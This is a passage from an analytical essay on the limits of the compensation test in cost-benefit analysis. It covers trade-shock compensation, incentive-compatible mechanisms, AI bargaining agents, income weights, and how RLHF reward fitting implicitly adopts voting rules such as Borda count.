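One response is to rule out compensation for some losses. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes a measure of value that is "non-compensatory at critical thresholds", so gains elsewhere could not offset a fall below a critical level.

### How often the test contradicts itself

Economists who use the test reply that its technical failures rarely matter for ordinary projects. A footbridge, for example, hardly changes the price of bread, and as long as relative prices stay the same, adding up gains and losses in money gives consistent results.

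Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) argue in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* that with unchanged technology, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people buy less of as they grow richer. When technology changes, a reversal requires that the group become able to produce more of some combinations of goods but less of others. New machines usually don't meet this condition, because they add to what the group can produce without taking anything away.

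They also ask why a group would stay in either state. In their example the goods are wheat and cotton, and the same land can grow either. If that were true of x and y, Ben could turn his 1x in State A into 1y, and Ann could turn her 1y in State B into 1x. The utilities would then be 2 and 4 in A, and 4 and 2 in B, and the test would approve neither move.

This is a good answer when the group can make such substitutions. But the proof of the general argument measures every gain and loss in a single good, which weakens the argument. Neither Ann nor Ben buys less of anything as they get richer, yet a reversal occurs because she would compensate him in y and he would compensate her in x. Only the move from A to B passes if all compensation must be in y, and only the move from B to A passes if it must be in x. Fixing the unit removes the contradiction, but the choice of unit then decides which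 state wins, much as it did with Mary's apple.

The compensation test is also less reliable for rules than for bridges or machines. Zerbe and Scott note that legal and institutional changes "can easily produce crossing production possibility frontiers", the condition under which reversals occur. A new fishing quota or tax schedule, for example, changes what people produce as well as who gets it.

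An analyst who checks a few hundred projects may never encounter a serious scoring error. An optimizer can compare millions of rules and keep the one with the highest score, so an error that is rare among all rules may be common among those with the highest scores. Suppose the true benefits of rules and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed around zero, with equal variance. On average, half of the winning rule's score is then error. Searching more rules tends to increase both the winning rule's true benefit and its error.

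The test's errors are also partly predictable, which makes the problem worse. Rules that shift burdens onto people with little money will tend to score too well. Some rules that change prices will too, if the score is the sum of willingness to pay. An optimizer rewarded for finding high scores will tend to find these rules even if it wasn't designed to look for them.

### Whether gains and losses even out

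According to the HET Website, Hicks argued in 1941 that uncompensated losers might still benefit in the long run if society followed the test consistently, because other decisions would favor them. Little replied that nothing guarantees the losers will ever benefit from those decisions.

The arithmetic supports Hicks if the losers are chosen at random. Suppose each of 100 decisions gives 1 coin to 60 people and takes 1 coin from the other 40, with new random groups each time. A person gains 20 coins on average, and only about 2 people in 100 end up behind. If the same 40 people lose every time, each of them loses 100 coins. The total net gain is the same in both cases, so the compensation test doesn't distinguish between them.

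Zerbe and Scott ran a more detailed simulation, with series of up to 100 public projects whose benefits exceeded their costs. They chose the beneficiaries of each project at random and divided the costs according to US income tax data. After about 20 projects, roughly 90 percent of people had come out ahead. Most of the rest were presumably rich taxpayers, since the top tenth paid about 70 percent of the costs. When everyone paid the same share, nobody had a net loss in most runs. Even when bad forecasts meant that 40 percent of the projects did more harm than good, an average of 78 percent of people came out ahead.

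Zerbe and Scott conclude that the case for cost-benefit analysis should rest on such series of decisions and that economists should stop using the compensation test to justify it. This is a better argument than Kaldor's because it relies on gains that people actually receive. But it depends heavily on who benefits from each project. In a further simulation, each win raised a person's chances of winning again, and each loss lowered them by the same amount. When this effect was below 10 percent, at least nine in ten people came out ahead in 91 percent of the runs. When the researchers allowed any effect below 30 percent, that figure fell to 60 percent of the runs. With stronger effects, the results varied so much that the researchers no longer expected nearly everyone to benefit.

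Wealth can create this kind of dependence without any favoritism. Someone who bears a large cost in one decision has less money, so her willingness to pay counts for less in the next. Zerbe and Scott themselves warn that this could lead to a "downward spiral". Lozada cites a mathematical model by Hackinen in which repeated use of the test concentrates wealth until one lucky person owns almost everything. In Lozada's own two-person example, which measures gains in goods, a person who controls the agenda can take everything the other owns through two changes that each pass Kaldor's version of the test.

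An optimizer is likely to make the dependence stronger, since it applies the same objective to data about the same people every time. Suppose the airport has to place ten flight paths in turn, and each could pass over either the rich household or the nine poorer ones. The test sends each path over the poorer households, so they end up with all ten. A human planner might feel that those households had suffered enough, but an optimizer would adjust for their past losses only if it had a record of them and an objective that took them into account.

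### Leaving redistribution to taxes

In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell gave the most influential defense of the test. They accepted that it ignores distribution, but argued that legal rules should maximize total gains and that governments should use income taxes to help the poor.

Suppose courts made rich drivers pay double damages after an accident. Becoming rich would be a little less attractive, and rich drivers would take more care than the risk of an accident justifies, perhaps by avoiding useful trips. An income tax that raised the same money would discourage earning about as much but wouldn't distort driving. Everyone could therefore be better off with ordinary damages and a higher tax on the rich.

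This is a strong argument against using every small rule to redistribute income, but it depends on the tax system actually redistributing it. The judge and economist Richard Posner attached that condition to his own defense of the test, setting distribution aside to the extent that it is "the proper business of some other branch of government" (quoted in Ellerman). If a legislature won't raise taxes after an AI system adopts the rule with the largest total, the poor lose and are not compensated. An apartment block or a fishing cooperative may have no power to tax.

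Income taxes also compensate people according to their income, but many losses have little to do with income. A higher tax on the rich could help poor households in general, but those under a flight path would get no more than equally poor households on a quiet street. The tax also cannot restore people's health or their right to speak their own language in court.

Choosing the goods and deciding the distribution are hard to separate even in theory. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, points out that the set of efficient outcomes generally shifts when the distribution of income changes. In the first example, B's goods are better if Ann is to have a utility of 2, and A's are better if she is to have 3.5. A designer therefore can't choose the goods first and leave the distribution to someone else.

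Finally, the argument assumes that the rule is separate from the tax that compensates its losers. In the common-fund game, the payback rule determines both how much the players contribute and who gets the coins. An AI system that designs such a rule, or a national tax schedule, has no other tax system to compensate the losers.

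## Paying losers or weighting their losses

In the port example, the winners can easily afford to pay the losers. If each of the 1,000 shoppers pays a levy of 11 coins out of the 50 they save, the levy raises enough to give each of the 20 dockers 550 coins for a loss of 500. Every shopper is then 39 coins ahead and every docker is 50 ahead, so the port and the levy together are a Pareto improvement. But somebody has to find out who will lose and how much, collect the money without using up the gain, and get it to the people who lose.

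Where paying losers isn't practical, an adviser can give poorer people's losses more weight in the total. This changes which rules pass, but it doesn't compensate a docker who loses out.

### Who got compensation after the China trade shock

Economists have long defended free trade by pointing out that the winners could compensate the losers. The growth of Chinese exports after 1990 showed how much the United States compensated them. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American local labor markets that competed with Chinese goods with others that mostly didn't. The exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and lower labor force participation. Public benefits rose there, but by far less than household incomes fell.

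The follow-up *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. From 2000 to 2019, income per person grew 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed area, and government transfers per person grew 1.8 points more. Because transfers started from a much smaller amount than income, the increase made up for only part of the income gap. Most of the extra money came from Social Security and Medicare, which people generally receive only once they have retired or qualified as disabled. Even with generous estimates of what consumers saved on cheaper goods, average real income fell in a substantial fraction of areas.

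Many of these places later recovered, but the people who had worked there in 2000 mostly did not. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) reports that new jobs outside manufacturing had fully replaced the lost ones by 2013. These new jobs went largely to immigrants and young people starting work, and about two thirds of the overall job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with slower wage growth. They also became less likely to move away, contrary to what economists had expected. A planner who looked only at the number of jobs in each area would have concluded that no one was left to compensate.

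Since 1962, the United States has had a program called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which pays for retraining and income support for people who lose their jobs to imports. In the exposed areas, other public benefits rose by roughly a hundred times as much as TAA payments.

Evaluations disagree about how much the program helped participants. A 2012 study for the Labor Department by the research firm Mathematica found that participants still earned less than similar jobless workers four years later. The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) instead compared workers whose petitions went to more lenient officials with those whose petitions went to stricter ones. The first group earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their advantage had faded by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because petitions are assigned to officials almost at random, while people who choose retraining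 may differ from those who don't.

According to the Department of Labor, the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program has been unable to certify new workers since July 1, 2022, when a termination clause in the law took effect. The department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) counts 1,147 pending petitions covering 192,296 workers. A 2026 House bill in the U.S. Congress would revive the program and let a single worker file a petition. The department has requested $28.8 million for the program in 2027, down from $50.3 million in 2026. The cheaper imports did not depend on renewal. If a rule takes effect at once but the compensation needs a new vote every few years, the losers bear the risk that the compensation will lapse.

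### Getting people to state their losses honestly

Even a government determined to pay losers has to learn how much each person loses, and people have a reason to exaggerate if a larger stated loss brings a larger payment. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment removes this incentive.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are deciding whether to close their street to cars. Each states what the closure is worth to them in coins, and the street closes if the sum is positive. Each person then pays for the harm that their own statement causes the others:

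payment = (the others' total if the group ignored this person) − (the others' total under the actual decision)

| | Value of closing the street | Decision without this person | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | Stay open (30 − 70 = −40) | 40 | +20 |
| Ben | 30 | Stay open (60 − 70 = −10) | 10 | +20 |
| Cat | −70 | Close (60 + 30 = 90) | 0 | −70 |

The sum is 20, so the street closes. None of them can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Ann can't lower her payment by stating a smaller number, because the payment depends only on what Ben and Cat say. If she claimed that the closure was worth only 30 to her, the street would stay open and she would lose her net gain of 20. Cat could keep the street open by claiming a loss of 100, but she would then have to pay the 90 coins that Ann and Ben would miss out on, which is more than the 70 she would save.

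Yet Cat loses 70 coins and gets nothing, because VCG payments make people honest about their losses without compensating them. Giving her the 50 coins that Ann and Ben paid wouldn't cover her loss, and it would also give her a reason to lie. If she claimed a loss of 85, the street would still close, Ann would pay 55 and Ben 25, and Cat would collect 80.

The group could keep Cat honest by paying her 90 coins for the closure, the full amount it is worth to the others. Her own statement wouldn't affect this sum, and she would gain 20 coins overall. But Ann and Ben together pay only 50, so somebody else would have to provide the other 40.

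Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks trained to return as much of the surplus from VCG auctions as possible without making it worthwhile for bidders to lie. They attribute the budget problem to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which seems to be a slip, since that theorem is about voting without payments. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved the relevant result, that no method can in general make honesty everyone's best choice, always reach the efficient decision and balance its budget.

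### What the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a weaker honesty requirement isn't enough to balance the budget when two people bargain over something one of them owns. Under this requirement, telling the truth only has to be best on average if the other person is honest too.

Suppose Eve has a right to quiet and her neighbor Dan wants to play the drums. Playing is worth between 0 and 100 coins to Dan and would cost Eve between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own figure. They want an arrangement in which Dan plays whenever it is worth more to him than it costs her, both are willing to take part, and no outsider adds money. By the theorem, no such arrangement exists. Dan has a reason to understate his value and Eve to overstate her cost, so they miss some deals that would help them both.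 Without a subsidy, the best arrangement lets Dan play only when his value exceeds her cost by at least 25 coins, which loses about 16 percent of the possible gains.

Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that the problem can disappear if the baseline gives people roughly equal shares. If Dan and Eve each controlled half of the evenings, neither would know in advance whether they would be buying or selling, so neither would have a clear reason to overstate or understate their figure.

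A rule that binds a whole group can be harder to agree on when the group is larger. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone must agree to take part, the chance of carrying out even a clearly worthwhile project can fall toward zero as the group grows. This happens because one person's statement hardly affects the decision in a large group, so a person risks almost nothing by exaggerating a loss.

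### The cost of raising the money

A designer can avoid the consent problem by taxing the winners, but taxes change behavior. Suppose a worker earns 10 coins an hour, would work 40 hours a week without a tax, and reduces her hours in proportion to the tax rate.

| Tax rate | Hours worked | Revenue | Value lost because she works less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| 40% | 24 | 96 | 32 |

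At a rate of 20 percent, she gives up 8 hours of work. The first hour she gives up was worth almost 2 coins more to her than an hour of leisure, and the last was worth barely more, so she loses an average of 1 coin per hour given up. Doubling the rate increases revenue by only half but quadruples the lost value.

Suppose a rule gives workers like her 116 coins each and takes 96 from somebody else. It passes the compensation test by 20 coins. But raising 96 coins through this tax costs each worker 128, which is more than she gained, so the winners could not compensate the losers and still gain. If the losers needed only 64 coins and the winners gained 84, raising the payment would cost each winner 72, and everyone could gain.

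### Taxes that share the gains from AI

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask what taxes would make the adoption of AI a Pareto improvement. In their model, AI can replace some workers, such as translators and customer-service staff, while other workers help build AI and also use it. As AI becomes more productive, total output rises, the builders' wages rise faster, and the replaceable workers' wages fall because they compete with a product that keeps getting cheaper.

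The table shows a simple case of the model in which the two kinds of worker are equal in number, both earn a wage of 100 before AI, and only the builders can produce AI.

| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Tax on builders that keeps the other group at 100 | Tax on builders that keeps incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
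| 16 | 25 | 400 | 18.8% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

Full compensation is hardest early on, when the replaceable workers have already lost half their wages and the builders aren't yet very rich. After that, the tax rate needed for compensation falls, while the rate needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. From the second row on, AI combined with either tax is a Pareto improvement on the situation before AI, but in the last row the replaceable workers get 100 under the compensation tax and 505 under the equal-sharing tax.

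In the model, replaceable workers who retrain as builders earn more, but the wage gap between the two groups stays the same during the transition. Taxing AI companies' profits may not be enough to compensate the workers. If a single company controls AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than the workers' losses, so the government also has to tax the builders.

The model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so raising the money does not reduce output. This assumption matters more at the peak rate of 25 percent, or at the rates near 50 percent that equal sharing would require, than at the low rates at the end of the transition. The model also treats everyone in a group alike. In reality, a translator who lost everything and one who lost a little would need different payments, so the government would again have to ask people how much they had lost.

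### AI agents that bargain for people

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining were free, people could settle such conflicts privately. A factory would pay its neighbors for the smoke, or they would pay it to stop, and any deal both sides accepted would be a Pareto improvement over no deal. In practice, finding and negotiating with thousands of neighbors costs more than most deals are worth. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to cut these costs drastically, because software can conduct many negotiations at once and doesn't run short of time.

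In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, describes how this might work. The agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery company's agent then either pays the family and their neighbors or picks another route. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes similar agents that could negotiate payment for writers and artists from the AI companies that use their work. Obadia (2026) sets out a program for the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on agents that negotiate agreements for people and verify that the other side keeps them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether language models can do this, in which self-interested agents write and carry out their own contracts.

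Easier negotiation would remove one obstacle to actually compensating losers, but people would still have private information. To deal with homeowners who demand an absurd price from a developer, Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately states the least they would accept and software turns these figures into one offer. Krier says honesty is then each owner's best strategy, because everyone receives the same price and exaggerating only puts the deal at risk.

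Paying every owner the same price can still reward exaggerated losses. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30 coins, and the developer would pay up to 150 in total. The lowest common price that satisfies everyone is 30 each. If the third owner claims to need 50, the price rises to 50 and the deal still goes through. Exaggerating doesn't help an owner whose figure is well below the price, but it does help the owner with the highest figure, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. Owners would have no reason to exaggerate if the developer had to name a price before hearing any figures. But an offer of 25 each would then fail because the third owner needs 30, even though the project is worth 150 to the developer and the owners' losses total only 60.

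Krier also suggests that a group that blocks a project should reimburse everyone who would have gained from it. This would put residents in Cat's position on the closed street. Someone who stands to lose 70 coins from a project worth 90 to the others would have to accept the loss or pay 90 to prevent it. The rule would discourage holdouts, but residents would no longer have a right to the status quo, and losers could go uncompensated. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and would leave that choice to democratic politics.

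Unequally capable agents are another problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who had no chance to approve the deals. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Anthropic's strongest model at the time or by a much smaller one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where half of all items sold for $12 or less. Yet people rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them.

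People with weaker agents aren't necessarily worse off than they would be with no deal, since they can still gain a little from a poor bargain. An agent that misjudges what its owner would accept is more dangerous. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already had. An agent that made a similar mistake about a child's asthma could sell something the family would never have given up.

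Paying people not to do harm can also encourage them to threaten it. If truck drivers have a right to use any street, a driver with no deliveries nearby could announce a route past the family's house and wait for an offer to change it. Something similar happened under a United Nations carbon-credit scheme, which let chemical plants earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some plants produced more of the waste while they could claim credits for it and less when they couldn't. Cheap agents would make it easier to find people worth threatening. A law giving the family a right to clean air removes this threat, but every such right has to be in place before the bargaining starts.

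### Harm that passes through a market

Some losses reach people outside the negotiation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the industry.

Suppose ten firms share a market. Automating a job saves a firm 40 coins, but the worker's lost spending costs the ten firms 6 coins each. The firm that automates gains 34 coins and the other nine lose 54 between them. If every firm automates one job, each saves 40 and loses 60, so both owners and workers are worse off. Keeping the jobs would be a Pareto improvement, but each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do.

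Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that giving every worker an AI agent to bargain with wouldn't solve this. Workers can negotiate severance pay with their own employer, which discourages some layoffs and replaces some of the lost spending. But most of the remaining damage falls on rival firms. An agreement among only some firms wouldn't account for the harm to the others, and each member would be tempted to break it. They conclude that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be 54 coins per job, the part of the damage that the firm doesn't bear.

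They say the obstacle would remain even if negotiation cost nothing. That depends on what negotiation includes. Their argument relies partly on firms being unable to observe how much their rivals automate, and Obadia's program is meant to make such things cheap to verify. If all ten firms could sign a binding contract and check that the others kept it, they could reach the same result as the tax. However, each firm would still prefer to stay out while the other nine signed, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on how to run their businesses.

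### Auctions over what a model writes

Bargaining over AI can also take the form of an auction. Paul Dütting and colleagues at Google proposed one in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), for cases such as an airline and a hotel that both want to influence an advertisement. Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives a probability for every possible next word, and submits a bid. In one version, the auction averages these probabilities with weights in proportion to the bids. If the airline bids 3 and the hotel 1, and their models give the word "fly" probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, the combined probability is

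0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

The process repeats for each word. The payments extend the idea of an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that advertisers have no reason to misstate how much they care.

This auction is a sensible way to divide advertising space, but it doesn't compensate losers, because the money goes to the company that runs it. The reader of the text makes no bid, and a competitor that can't afford one has no influence. If a group used such an auction to decide the wording of a shared rule, its richest members would have the most say and the others would receive no compensation.

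### Giving poorer people's losses more weight

When nobody is going to pay the losers, an adviser can still stop treating a coin as equally valuable to everyone. A common method multiplies each person's gain or loss by

(income / median income)<sup>−ε</sup>

where ε (epsilon) describes how quickly the value of extra money falls as people grow richer. At ε = 0, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary sum of gains and losses. At ε = 1, a coin is worth twice as much to someone with half the income.

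In the airport example, moving a flight path away from one household with an income of $200,000 was worth $4,000 to that household. Each of the nine households with an income of $20,000 needed $408 to put up with the noise. Suppose the median income is $60,000.

| ε | Weight of the rich household | Weight of each poorer household | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Move the flight path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
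| 0 | 1 | 1 | $4,000 | $3,672 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.00 | $1,200 | $11,016 | No |
| 1.4 | 0.19 | 4.66 | $741 | $17,095 | No |

The noise costs every household about the same share of its income, so at ε = 1 each household's loss counts almost equally, and the total weighted loss is about nine times the weighted gain. An ε of just 0.04 is enough to reverse the original verdict. In the common-fund game, with weights based on the players' endowments, the relative rule scores higher than the proportional rule only when ε is above about 0.27.

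The choice of ε is partly a question of fact, since researchers can estimate it from how people save, insure themselves and take risks. But using such an estimate to compare a rich person with a poor one requires assuming that people with the same income get the same satisfaction from an extra coin, an assumption Robbins questioned.

The economist Arnold Harberger pointed out in 1978 that such weights can also justify very wasteful transfers. At ε = 1.4, a dollar counts 25 times as much for a household with $20,000 as for one with $200,000. A rule that takes $25 from the rich household and delivers $1 to the poor one therefore passes, even if the other $24 is lost. An ordinary tax and transfer would deliver far more of the money. An optimizer that maximizes a weighted sum should therefore be able to compare each rule with cheaper ways of helping the same people, such as a simple payment.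 Otherwise, it may adopt needlessly expensive rules.

Income weights also help only people with low incomes. An outvoted minority with average incomes has a weight of 1, so its losses count the same as they would without weights. Weighted losses are still added to other people's gains, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them.

### Weights in official guidance

Britain has allowed such weights for longer than the United States. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, included them in its 2003 edition, and the 2022 edition suggests an ε of 1.3. Analysts don't have to use them, and those who do should also show the results without them.

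In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyze the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version asked them to describe, separately from the main calculation, who gains and who loses. A revision in November 2023 permitted weights and recommended an ε of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

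American agencies already depart from willingness to pay by generally using the same value for reducing anyone's risk of death, although richer people would pay more to reduce theirs. This has much the same effect as an income weight, so adding one would count the same difference twice.

Governments have also begun to use AI on regulations, but the official descriptions of these tools don't cover compensation or weights. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a review of the state's regulations with AI agents. According to the governor's office, the tool would flag rules that contradict the law, repeat each other or are wordier than necessary, as part of a drive to cut regulatory requirements. The British government's Consult tool sorts the public's responses to proposed policies into themes, and its developers judge it by how closely it matches the work of human officials.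 Neither task involves judging whether a rule's gains justify its losses. But shortening a regulation can create losers if one of the deleted requirements protected somebody.

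## Which criterion preference training implements

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences determine how much each person counts, as does an official who weights losses by income. The official has to choose the weights openly, but the developers set them inside a fitting procedure, where they are easy to overlook. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences "implicitly defines a collective decision rule".

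### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers read a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developers pool everyone's choices and fit a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses A over B with probability

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

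This is the same S-shaped curve as in the voting formula of Democratic AI. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result: the trained model produces answer *y* with a probability proportional to

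*π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × exp(*t* × *r*(*y*))

where *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and *t* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Preference training gives each answer a single score, regardless of who judged it. Fitting the scores treats disagreement between labelers as noise around a shared opinion. When labelers really want different things, the scores determine whose preference prevails.

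### Sixty people against forty

If 60 people in a group of 100 prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility each, and the other 40 prefer answer B by 3 units each, B has the higher total utility. Choosing B over A lowers the first group's total by 60 units and raises the second group's by 120.

Let each person choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a sensitivity *s*. The share of choices that go to A is then

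0.6 × σ(*s*) + 0.4 × σ(−3*s*)

The table assumes that the original model gave A and B equally often.

| | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters choose A | 73% | 99% |
| B's supporters choose A | 5% | 0% |
| Share of all choices for A | 46% | 60% |
| Reward of A minus reward of B | −0.17 | +0.39 |
| Trained model gives A, *t* = 1 | 46% | 60% |
| Trained model gives A, *t* = 10 | 15% | 98% |

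At sensitivity 1, A's supporters often pick B because they only slightly prefer A, and the reward model scores B higher. At sensitivity 5, nearly everyone picks their own favorite, and A scores higher. The ranking switches at a sensitivity of about 1.6. People's preferences are the same in both columns, and only the consistency of their choices changes.

As in Democratic AI, strength of feeling affects the result only through the noise, and its effect soon levels off. If B's supporters preferred it by 30 units instead of 3, A's share at sensitivity 1 would fall only from 46 to 44 percent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar case in which 70 percent of people prefer one option by 1 unit. Even at sensitivity 1, RLHF picks that option however much the other 30 percent dislike it.

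They also show that, for normally distributed data, RLHF recovers an average of people's preferences weighted by the variance of each person's choices. That variance is about 0.01 for someone who answers a question the same way 99 percent of the time, and 0.25 for someone who picks at random. RLHF therefore gives less weight to a unit of utility from someone who is sure of what they want, which is nearly the reverse of weighting people's votes by their stakes.

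### When there are more than two answers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that with many answers, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer on the list. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and a separate score for every answer. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the answers in the same order.

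Borda count can disagree with majority approval, for example when the same 60 and 40 people choose without noise and the list includes a third answer.

| Third answer | The 60 rank | The 40 rank | Borda count of A | Of B | Of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, a worse version of B | A, B, C | B, C, A | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| D, a worse version of A | A, D, B | B, A, D | 80% | 40% | 30% |

With C on the list, B gets the highest reward even though A beats both other answers by 60 to 40. With D on the list, A gets the highest reward, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This dependence on which answers are listed is a practical problem because the list usually comes from a language model, which may write one answer in five versions and another in only one. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers with close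 neighbors, though someone still has to define "close".

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This apparent data-cleaning step can replace one voting rule with another. According to Halpern and colleagues, the resulting scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat head to head. Under this rule, A wins in both rows of the table.

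Borda count also gives people an incentive to lie about their preferences. In the first row, the 60 can get A chosen by claiming that C is better than B, which cuts B's count from 70 to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labelers who want to influence a model have this incentive.

The main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and may leave poorer students unable to afford college. The reward model's input includes the answer but not the income of the student who judged it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range would indicate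 disagreement. Developers would then know about the conflict but would still have to decide how to settle it.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so in practice it calculates scores from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit can then reverse a preference that everyone shares. It can also contradict a consistent majority ranking that different weights would have reproduced.

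Their counterexample has three answers and a near-copy of each. The table adds numbers to it, with 60 people who share one ranking and 40 who share another.

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Rank for the 60 | Rank for the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
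| c | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

All 100 people prefer c′ to c, yet c gets the higher score. Weights of 1 and 3 on the two features would reproduce the majority's whole ranking, including this pair, but the fitted weights are about 0.22 and 0.09. Twelve of the fifteen pairs involve answers that are far apart, such as a and c, and these pairs largely determine the weights. Since c and c′ have almost the same features, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the fitting error.

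Misranking two near-identical answers would do little harm, and the theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. But the Pareto standard requires at least that a rule respect unanimous preferences, and every standard voting rule does so. The Bradley-Terry fit does too when each answer has its own score, because if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer also does at least as well as the other against any third. The failure comes from computing all the scores from a few shared weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to more flexible reward models.

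Ge and colleagues show that fitting the weights to the majority's choice on each pair respects consistent majorities, but that any linear method that uses only majority choices can still violate a unanimous preference. Their own method satisfies both conditions. It rules out any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those that a weighted sum could still put there.

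### Answering as a random labeler would

The Borda result identifies the highest-scoring answer, but a language model doesn't have to give that answer every time. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine a model that chooses between two answers with exactly the probabilities that the fit predicts. They prove that each person's average welfare is the same as if someone drew a labeler at random for every query and gave the answer that labeler would choose.

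The proof assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, and that the queries people send have the same distribution as those in training. With the best-fitting weights, the model's choices have the same average effect on every feature as the labelers' choices. A person's average utility depends only on those averages, so it is also the same under both sets of choices.

In the 60/40 example at sensitivity 5, such a model gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Even a persistent minority gets its preferred answer in proportion to its share of the labels, though that share can be far below its share of the population, as with the low-income students. This protection also depends on the model choosing answers at random with the fitted probabilities. With *t* = 10 in the earlier table, the developers have pushed the model so hard toward high rewards that it gives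 A 98 percent of the time.

The match holds on average over all queries, not for each one, so it doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues. A model could reverse a unanimous preference on one query and make up for it on others.

Drawing a labeler at random can also greatly reduce total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit, because a small group may care enormously about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. They didn't find this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. But among 2,387 people who compared language-model answers, both RLHF and maximizing total welfare would have left some worse off than if the model had picked its answers by coin toss.

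### Nash learning

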